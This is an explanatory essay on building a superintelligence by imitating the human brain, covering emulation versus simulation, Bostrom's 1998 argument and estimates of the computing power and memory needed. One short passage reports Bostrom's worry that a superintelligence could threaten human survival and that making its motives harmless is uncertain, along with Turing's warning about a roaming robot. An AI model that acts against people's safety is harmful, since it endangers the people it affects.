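# Building a superintelligence by imitating the human brain: computing power, software, senses, a body, and the dangers of letting it move

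## What it means to imitate a brain

One proposed way to build a machine more intelligent than any person is to imitate the human brain. This can mean copying a particular brain into software, cell by cell, and running the copy. It can also mean building something new on the brain's principles, such as its way of learning and its layout at birth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that borrowing these principles could lead to superhuman AI within a few decades. Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap for copying a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

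### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them and sends out a signal. Branches called dendrites collect its input, and a fibre called an axon carries its output to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to send a signal.

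That signal is the spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which a neuron produces when its combined input passes a threshold. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so what matters is when they come and how many there are. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, in hertz (Hz). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives firing rates in the mouse from below 0.001 Hz, less than one spike in a quarter of an hour, to 50 Hz or more, depending on the type of cell and what the animal is doing.

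Average firing rates are low because spikes use energy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated an upper limit for the fruit fly. The oxygen that a resting fly brain consumes is enough to make about 5.1 × 10¹² molecules per second of ATP, the cell's fuel. Dividing that by 140,000 neurons, and then by roughly 9 million ATP molecules per spike, gives about 4 spikes per second for each neuron. The figure for ATP per spike comes from a calculation for a different insect, the blowfly, and the estimate leaves out the energy that synapses and resting cells use, so the true average is probably lower. Though crude, the estimate suggests that the neurons in a brain do not all fire at their maximum rate.

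Synapses also change, a property called plasticity. A synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells it joins, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Neuroscientists consider these changes the main physical basis of learning.

Neuromodulation is slower and more diffuse. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin, along with many short protein fragments called neuropeptides, alter how whole groups of neurons respond to their input, so the same wiring can behave differently at different times. Studies that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors for only a few.

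The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, the adult fruit fly about 140,000, the mouse about 70 million and the human about 86 billion. These counts come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report. Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, and the website lists that figure as still to be determined. The usual range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Bostrom's 1998 figures of 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each give a total of 500 trillion.

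### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that lets an old console game run on a laptop reproduces the console's memory and the steps by which its processor changed that memory, but not the voltages in the chips, because the game does not depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. They describe whole-brain emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Unlike a simulation, which mimics outward results, an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of description.

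They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain moves from one state to the next by a rule f, and a function g turns its state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the brain has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It is a simulation if, when it starts in nearly the same state as the brain and receives the same input, its output matches the brain's within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without that condition, a model could work quite differently inside and still produce the right output because G was cleverly chosen.

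Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two no longer behave alike. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation then has to stay within the range of what the original might have done, but need not match it spike for spike.

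Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

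By this standard, today's language models are simulations, and *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes them as widely successful ones. Schons, who led the work on the report, said in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture. This usage can be confusing because neuroscientists also use "brain simulation" loosely for any large model of neurons, including models with a good deal of real biology in them.

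Brain-inspired AI falls in between. It borrows features of brains, such as a learning rule or a layout, without trying to copy any particular brain. The boundaries are blurry, since a language model is itself an artificial neural network, and its distant ancestors were simplified models of nerve cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares brain-inspired AI to cut glass, which sparkles like a diamond without being one, and an emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. The comparison is fair for a neuroscientist, who wants to study the brain itself, but someone who only wants a very capable machine may be content with brain-inspired AI.

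Another objection is philosophical: even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer falls short of duplicating a brain. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper prompted by computer chips with brain-like circuits, defines a simulation as anything that shares only a mathematical structure with its target. A duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and runs on the same relevant causal processes. Software doesn't have a voltage just because it computes one, so on this view much of what Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation would count as simulation. The dispute matters for consciousness, but much less for intelligence if intelligence means what a system can do.

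### How much detail is enough

An emulation reproduces the brain's causal processes "at a chosen level" of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Their project assumes what they call scale separation, which means that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, a modeller can replace the finer details with a simpler rule and still get the right behaviour. Physicists can do this with a laser, predicting how its beam builds up without following every atom, but they can't do it with a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry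 inside each cell.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that includes approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome (a synapse-by-synapse map of which neurons connect to which), represents the diversity of cell types, uses at least point neurons, and runs at the timescale of spikes. A point neuron is a model cell with no internal shape, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The website edition of their work defines "whole brain" as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full report defines it as 90% of the neurons.

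Schons, writing for a lay audience, uses a stricter working definition that he calls biologically faithful emulation. It includes several things that the minimal definition leaves out.

| | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Cells | Diverse cell types | Diverse types, including cells other than neurons |
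| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Detailed neurons with several compartments |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not on the list | Virtual body |

The gap between the columns is large. A model whose synapses never change could qualify as a minimal emulation, but it could not learn the way a brain does.

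Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the baseline for a minimal emulation does not show that a model is accurate. Accuracy depends on how well the model's predictions match a real brain. A modeller could include every neuron and synapse of a fly, get the strengths of the synapses wrong, and end up with a minimal emulation that does not behave like a fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom's older scale ranks brain imitations by accuracy. The lowest levels are collections of data: an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The next level is a model that produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, followed by one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Above that is a model recognisably like one individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. The highest levels are filling a human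 social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original, which Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set aside. A project aimed at superintelligence could stop at the species-typical level, because it doesn't need any particular person's memories.

### Bostrom's argument of 1998

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. It would have to surpass people in social skills and wisdom as well as in creative scientific work. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition also excludes a chess program, which excels in only one field.

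His argument that imitating the brain could produce such an intellect comes down to five premises:

1. Computers will become powerful enough to match the processing that a human brain does. His low and high estimates of the power required differ by a factor of a thousand.
2. The brain learns by a very limited set of rules, perhaps only two or three, and researchers are not far from knowing them.
3. Researchers can find an adequate initial architecture, meaning the structure a brain has before experience shapes it, without having to transcribe a vast amount of inborn detail.
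4. Engineers can give the system a rich flow of sensory input, using video cameras, microphones and touch sensors that already existed in 1998.
5. Once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow soon.

The first four premises are supposed to yield a machine that learns much as a child does, by interacting with the adults and objects around it, and that reaches human-level intelligence. Bostrom gives several reasons for the last step, from there to superintelligence. AI systems would help to build better ones. Faster chips would run the same mind at a higher speed, which he calls weak superintelligence. A machine could also copy a skill from another machine without repeating the training.

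Bostrom says that imitating the brain requires powerful hardware, learning rules, architecture and sensory input, but the conclusion depends on these also being sufficient. Some further assumptions help to support that. He bets that a modeller can replace real neurons with simple standardised elements. He grants that the balance of neurotransmitters is crucial to a working brain, but thinks it carries little information compared with the pattern of synapses. He also sets aside the idea that thought depends on quantum effects.

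Bostrom's forecast doesn't require whole-brain emulation. It concerns the point at which researchers know the brain's basic principles well enough to use them, "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". He discusses copying a particular brain only in a 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of the same approach. Borrowing the brain's principles requires understanding how it learns, whereas emulation, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right, requires only a complete enough record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. Researchers could therefore emulate a brain without knowing why it is intelligent. A failure to emulate a mouse would not refute the 1998 argument, but a successful emulation of a human would make its second and third premises unnecessary, because the copy would include the learning rules and the architecture.

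### Robot limbs, and Turing's objection

In Bostrom's fourth premise, sensory input flows only from the world to the machine. For interaction, he suggests in a single sentence connecting the system to robot limbs and a speaker, but he does not discuss what the limbs might do to people nearby. He does discuss a danger that applies even to a machine with no moving parts. He writes that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy or even the survival of the human species, and that whether designers could reliably make its motives harmless was a contentious question.

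The mathematician Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. He described the idea in *Intelligent machinery*, a typescript that the bibliography *Turing Sources* lists as a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing warned that the danger to ordinary citizens would be serious. He thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. His alternative was a brain more or less without a body, with at most the means to see, hear and speak. It could work on languages, translation, cryptography, mathematics and games such as chess.

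## Computing power needed to match what the brain does

Bostrom's first premise was that computers would become powerful enough to match the human brain's processing. Testing it requires an estimate of the computing power needed, which depends on what counts as a match. Copying the brain's workings in fine detail takes far more computing power than doing the brain's job by some other method, and only the second requirement matters here. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers. Bostrom uses the looser term "ops".

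### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom starts from anatomy. He takes 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, has each synapse carry 100 signals per second, and gives each signal "say, 5 bits" of information:

10¹¹ × 5 × 10³ × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He gives the result as 10¹⁷ ops, counting each bit as one operation. He thinks the true figure cannot be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

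Better values for the inputs have since become available. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He uses the usual range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz. He also counts one operation per signal in his simplest model, since a computer can add a whole number in one step however many bits it has. Putting these values into Bostrom's sum gives the following:

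| Input changed | Bostrom's value | New value | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Signals per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| All three | – | – | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

The average firing rate affects the estimate most, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but, as in the fruit fly, the brain's energy supply keeps the average much lower. Carlsmith relies mainly on an energy calculation by Lennie (2003), which gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second (Hz) in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Even with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, the calculation gives only 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and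 13 Hz would use more than the whole body. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may miss large numbers of cells that rarely fire.

Bostrom's figure of 100 can be defended as a clock speed. He says in a note to his paper that 100 Hz corresponds to updating the model every 10 milliseconds. If a program has to update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, the firing rate doesn't affect how much computation it needs. With a time step of one millisecond and one operation per update, it needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's lower figures assume that the program does nothing at a synapse until a spike reaches it. The assumption is reasonable, since some brain simulations already work that way, but the figures would be much higher without it.

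### Scaling up from the retina

Bostrom's lower figure, 10¹⁴, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who asked what it would cost to do one part of the brain's job in software. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its task is fairly well understood. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on one small patch of the scene, and took the retina's work to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which separate images begin to blur together for a human viewer:

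10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to challenge. Besides finding edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adjust to changes in lighting. Carlsmith estimates that two artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output, one fitted to salamander cells and the other to primate cells, would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks predict the firing of individual cells, which may be harder than extracting the information the rest of the brain uses.

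Estimates for the retina can also be scaled up to the whole brain by number of neurons or synapses instead of by weight. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the measure, Moravec's 10⁹ becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵, and the neural-network figures become 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Sandberg preferred to scale by neurons because the retina and the brain are built so differently. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

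This estimate assumes that a piece of retina does about as much computing as a piece of cortex. Bostrom argues that if anything the retina should do more, since evolution has had longer to perfect a low-level task like edge detection. That is a fair argument about efficiency, but the cortex also does different work. It learns more, its neurons have more connections, and signals travel around it in loops, whereas in the retina they flow almost entirely one way. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reports that a similar calculation for early hearing also gives 10¹⁴. This adds only limited support, because early hearing also relies on a specialised sensory circuit, which may differ from the cortex in the same ways.

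### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method and gives it less weight than the mechanistic method, which builds on the kind of counting Bostrom did. The mechanistic method rests on the idea that what happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program can ignore everything else. Carlsmith therefore adds up the computing power needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for every other kind of signal.

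For ordinary signalling, he starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. The simplest model needs one operation per spike, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. He allows up to 100 operations per spike, partly because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over several milliseconds. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. A very simple rule like those used in artificial neural networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through the cell membrane, takes about a million. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons again gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think the top of that range reflects more detail than is needed to match the brain's performance.

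The other two methods are less direct. The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at body temperature for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If the brain erases bits whenever it does arithmetic, as an ordinary computer does, this number would be a ceiling on what it can compute. The brain may not work that way, however, and in theory a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thinks that matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing power than this ceiling, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it does not.

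The communication method compares how fast information moves within the brain and within computers, and assumes that a well-designed system's computing power is in proportion to that speed. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his longer report, cites two attempts to use this method without endorsing either.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
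|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells, and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, Moravec's calculation | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex, image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy cost of erasing bits | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
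| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The visual cortex row shows how uncertain some of these numbers are. A network that sorts photographs into categories needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. To scale that up, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the network would need to be to match human vision. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are 1% and 100 times, and they lead to an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

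Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These estimates leave room for a substantial chance, though below 50%, that the requirement falls between the two figures. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

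These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer. He also applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip, the V100, as if nobody knew how it worked. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10¹⁴. Counting the brain's parts could overestimate the computing power needed in the same way.

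### Dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals

A common objection is that counts like these treat neurons as too simple. Besides passing signals to the cell body, dendrites can produce their own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a stronger effect than the same inputs spread out. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith estimates that running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

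He doubts that the brain's performance depends on all of that. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a smaller network might be enough. And a system that takes a lot of computing power to predict isn't necessarily doing useful computing itself. A hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer, for example, even though it may take one to predict its path.

Carlsmith also argues that the shape of dendrites limits how much their processing can add to the computation needed. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 operations, and calculating whether the neuron fires takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch does a similar 10-operation calculation before passing its result to the cell body, the total rises only from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these branch calculations than there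 are inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

Carlsmith points out a gap in that argument. The argument compares the computation needed for a single time step in which the program adds up every input, whereas his main estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If a program had to work out every branch's decision every millisecond, the branches could account for most of the computation. With 100 to 1,000 branches per neuron and 10 operations per decision, the total comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The higher figure is ten times the top of his range, but the seven-layer network would need 2,000 times as much as that.

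Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, probably matter less. A study of zebrafish found that one type, the astrocyte, keeps track of failed actions and prompts the fish to change its behaviour, though neuroscientists long thought that glia only supported neurons. Carlsmith accepts that glia help process information. But the brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each one took as much computing power to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double at most, which hardly matters when the estimates already differ by factors of thousands. Glia also use much less energy than neurons, which suggests that they process less information. However, a single human astrocyte may be in contact with about two million synapses, so modelling one could take more computing power than modelling a neuron.

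Slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides affect what the brain does, but Carlsmith argues that simulating them should take little computing power. Because they act on whole groups of neurons, a program can track one level for many cells. Releases may also be infrequent, since a nerve ending may need to fire several hundred times before it releases a single packet. He admits that slow signaling may not be simple, because a great many slow processes could interact at once. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told him that researchers usually separate fast and slow processes partly because of the limits of experiments, and that the two affect each other in a real brain.

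Learning is a bigger worry, and Carlsmith counts it among his largest uncertainties. He allows up to 100 operations per spike for it. That is generous compared with the standard training method for artificial networks, which only about doubles the computation needed to run them. But nobody knows which method the brain uses. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels, the pores that let current into a neuron, as well as its synapses. This would take more computation, because there are far more channels than synapses.

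### Comparison with today's hardware

When Carlsmith was writing in 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, already above the top of his mechanistic range.

Hardware has improved a great deal since then. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, released in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A single chip therefore reaches Carlsmith's central figure, with more precision than the 8 bits he guesses would be enough. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which have a combined rating of roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 1,000 times Bostrom's upper figure, and it meets or exceeds nearly every estimate in the table. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million H100s, or fewer of the newer, faster chips.

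Bostrom's first premise now looks right on raw speed, but memory is a tighter constraint than he expected. He guessed that each synapse stores about one byte, which comes to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes for the brain. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take between 1,250 and 12,500 of them, even though one is fast enough. Bostrom thought speed would be the bottleneck because computers had long had about one byte of memory for every operation per second. The H100 has one byte for every 12,500 operations per second. A large data centre has enough memory in total, but it has to move data between thousands of chips quickly enough to keep them busy. Carlsmith leaves this problem out of his estimates by assuming plenty of memory and fast connections.

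### Operations without a program

A fast enough computer still needs a program that makes it intelligent. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, but Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had blamed AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. That explanation is plausible for those decades, but it gets weaker as hardware improves.

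Bostrom's lower figure of 10¹⁴ ops also depends on replacing groups of about 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job using less computation, and for most of the brain nobody knows what that job is. He concedes that unless researchers can design these replacements without first building a whole brain, they will only be able to reduce the computation after human-level AI already exists. The first such system might therefore need computing power closer to his upper figure.

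All of the estimates above are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. AI developers mostly get their programs by training, which means running a network on a huge number of examples and adjusting it after each batch. Carlsmith describes this as turning computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training.

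Training a brain-like system might take about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. This rough estimate assumes that the machine starts with whatever a newborn's brain already has and learns from as few examples as a person does. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, training would take about 10²⁷ operations. Colossus, as it was in 2024, could in principle do 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. In practice it would take longer, because one person's experiences come in order and a computer can't easily divide them among 100,000 chips.

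## Computing power and memory needed to copy how the brain works

Copying the brain's workings takes more computing power than matching its performance, because a copy has to keep track of everything at the chosen level of detail, whether or not it affects the result. A program that only does the brain's job can ignore an idle synapse or replace a whole circuit with a shortcut. Most brain simulations do neither. They advance in small steps of time, typically 0.1 milliseconds, and recalculate every neuron and synapse at each step. With a single operation per synapse, the sum is:

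10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 10⁴ steps per second = 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

That is 1,000 to 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the brain.

Synapses account for most of the computation. A simple model neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and even the Hodgkin–Huxley equations need only about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A realistic model has to update each synapse between spikes to follow the gradual rise and fall of each spike's effect.

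### The cost of each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human brain emulation would need at most of their eleven levels of detail. For each level they multiplied the number of quantities to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. For a model that includes the chemistry inside cells, they divided the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each, and allowed 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second:

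10¹⁶ × 100 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

| Level | Finest detail in the model | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | No estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
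| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes within the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

They gave no figures for level 1, abstract modules of information processing, or for level 11, quantum interactions. The rest are order-of-magnitude estimates, and not all of them follow from their assumptions. At level 4, they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not the 10¹⁸ they listed.

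Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as level 4 but only a quarter more memory. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments at level 5, or about 10,000 per neuron, each with its own currents to calculate. A model with far fewer compartments would need far less computing power.

Simulating individual molecules, at the bottom of the table, is out of reach because it would take 10²³ times the rated speed of the Colossus data centre in 2024. Scientists do simulate single ion channels atom by atom, but Zanichelli and colleagues say these runs usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds. A channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply numbers for simpler neuron models, not to form part of an emulation.

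More detailed levels have the advantage of requiring less understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but nobody knows the rules by which whole brain regions process information. A modeller can therefore use computing power to make up for some ignorance about the brain, within the limits of the available hardware.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when each level would become affordable, using a fast trend based on supercomputers and a slower one based on ordinary computers. On the fast trend, a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2008. That was already wrong at the time, because the Roadrunner supercomputer had only just reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵. The slower trend gave about 2023, which was close. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million. On the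 slower trend, the 10²² FLOP/s of level 5 would cost a billion dollars in about 2049. AI data centres have far exceeded 10¹⁸, but with 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rate supercomputers.

### Why the necessary level is unknown

Most participants at the 2007 workshop chose levels 4 to 6, a range across which the computing power needed differs by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought more abstract models might be enough, while two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. The neuroscientist John Fiala argued that level 4 is the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain. He thought a model would probably need level 6 or a more detailed level to include everything that ion channels, signalling molecules and the randomness of synapses add to the brain's computation.

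The poll is weak evidence. It was hardly a survey of neuroscientists, since the participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name include the economist Robin Hanson and several philosophers. No experiment since then has settled the question. The direct way to settle it would be to build a very detailed model that behaves like real brain tissue, then remove details one at a time until the behaviour changes. Sandberg and Bostrom call the detailed version a "gold standard" model, and nobody has one for a whole brain.

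Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings of a neuron model can produce much the same output, so a model that fits recordings well may still have the wrong mechanism. Adding detail can make this worse, because it gives the modeller more numbers to set.

Small disturbances in the brain can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour, so a modeller can't assume that they average out. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. However, this result doesn't rule out a simpler description of the chemistry inside each cell. The first emulation might also need more detail than later ones, because its builders wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out.

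### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the cost of two kinds of model near the cheap end of the range. The simpler one uses point neurons of a type known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has one changing quantity, its voltage u, which follows the equation

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage, u, leaks back towards its resting value, u_rest. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. The synapses in this scenario produce a current that rises and fades after each spike, but their strength never changes. Unlike some real neurons, this kind of neuron in its basic form can't fire in bursts or shift its threshold.

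The second scenario divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each. This is probably enough to capture some of the processing in dendrites. The synapses also have short-term plasticity. Spikes use up a synapse's limited resources, which recover over time, so a busy synapse can weaken for a while. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that this is still far from full biological realism, and that a very detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, with correspondingly more computing power and memory.

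Both scenarios leave out neuromodulation, glia and all long-term changes in synapses. An emulation built this way could not form new memories, which Bostrom's machine would need to do. The estimates also exclude the work of fitting a model to data before running it, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general figures.

The website edition of Zanichelli and colleagues gives about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, where a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The speed agrees with the calculation for updating every synapse. It is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5, mainly because Zanichelli and colleagues use five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000.

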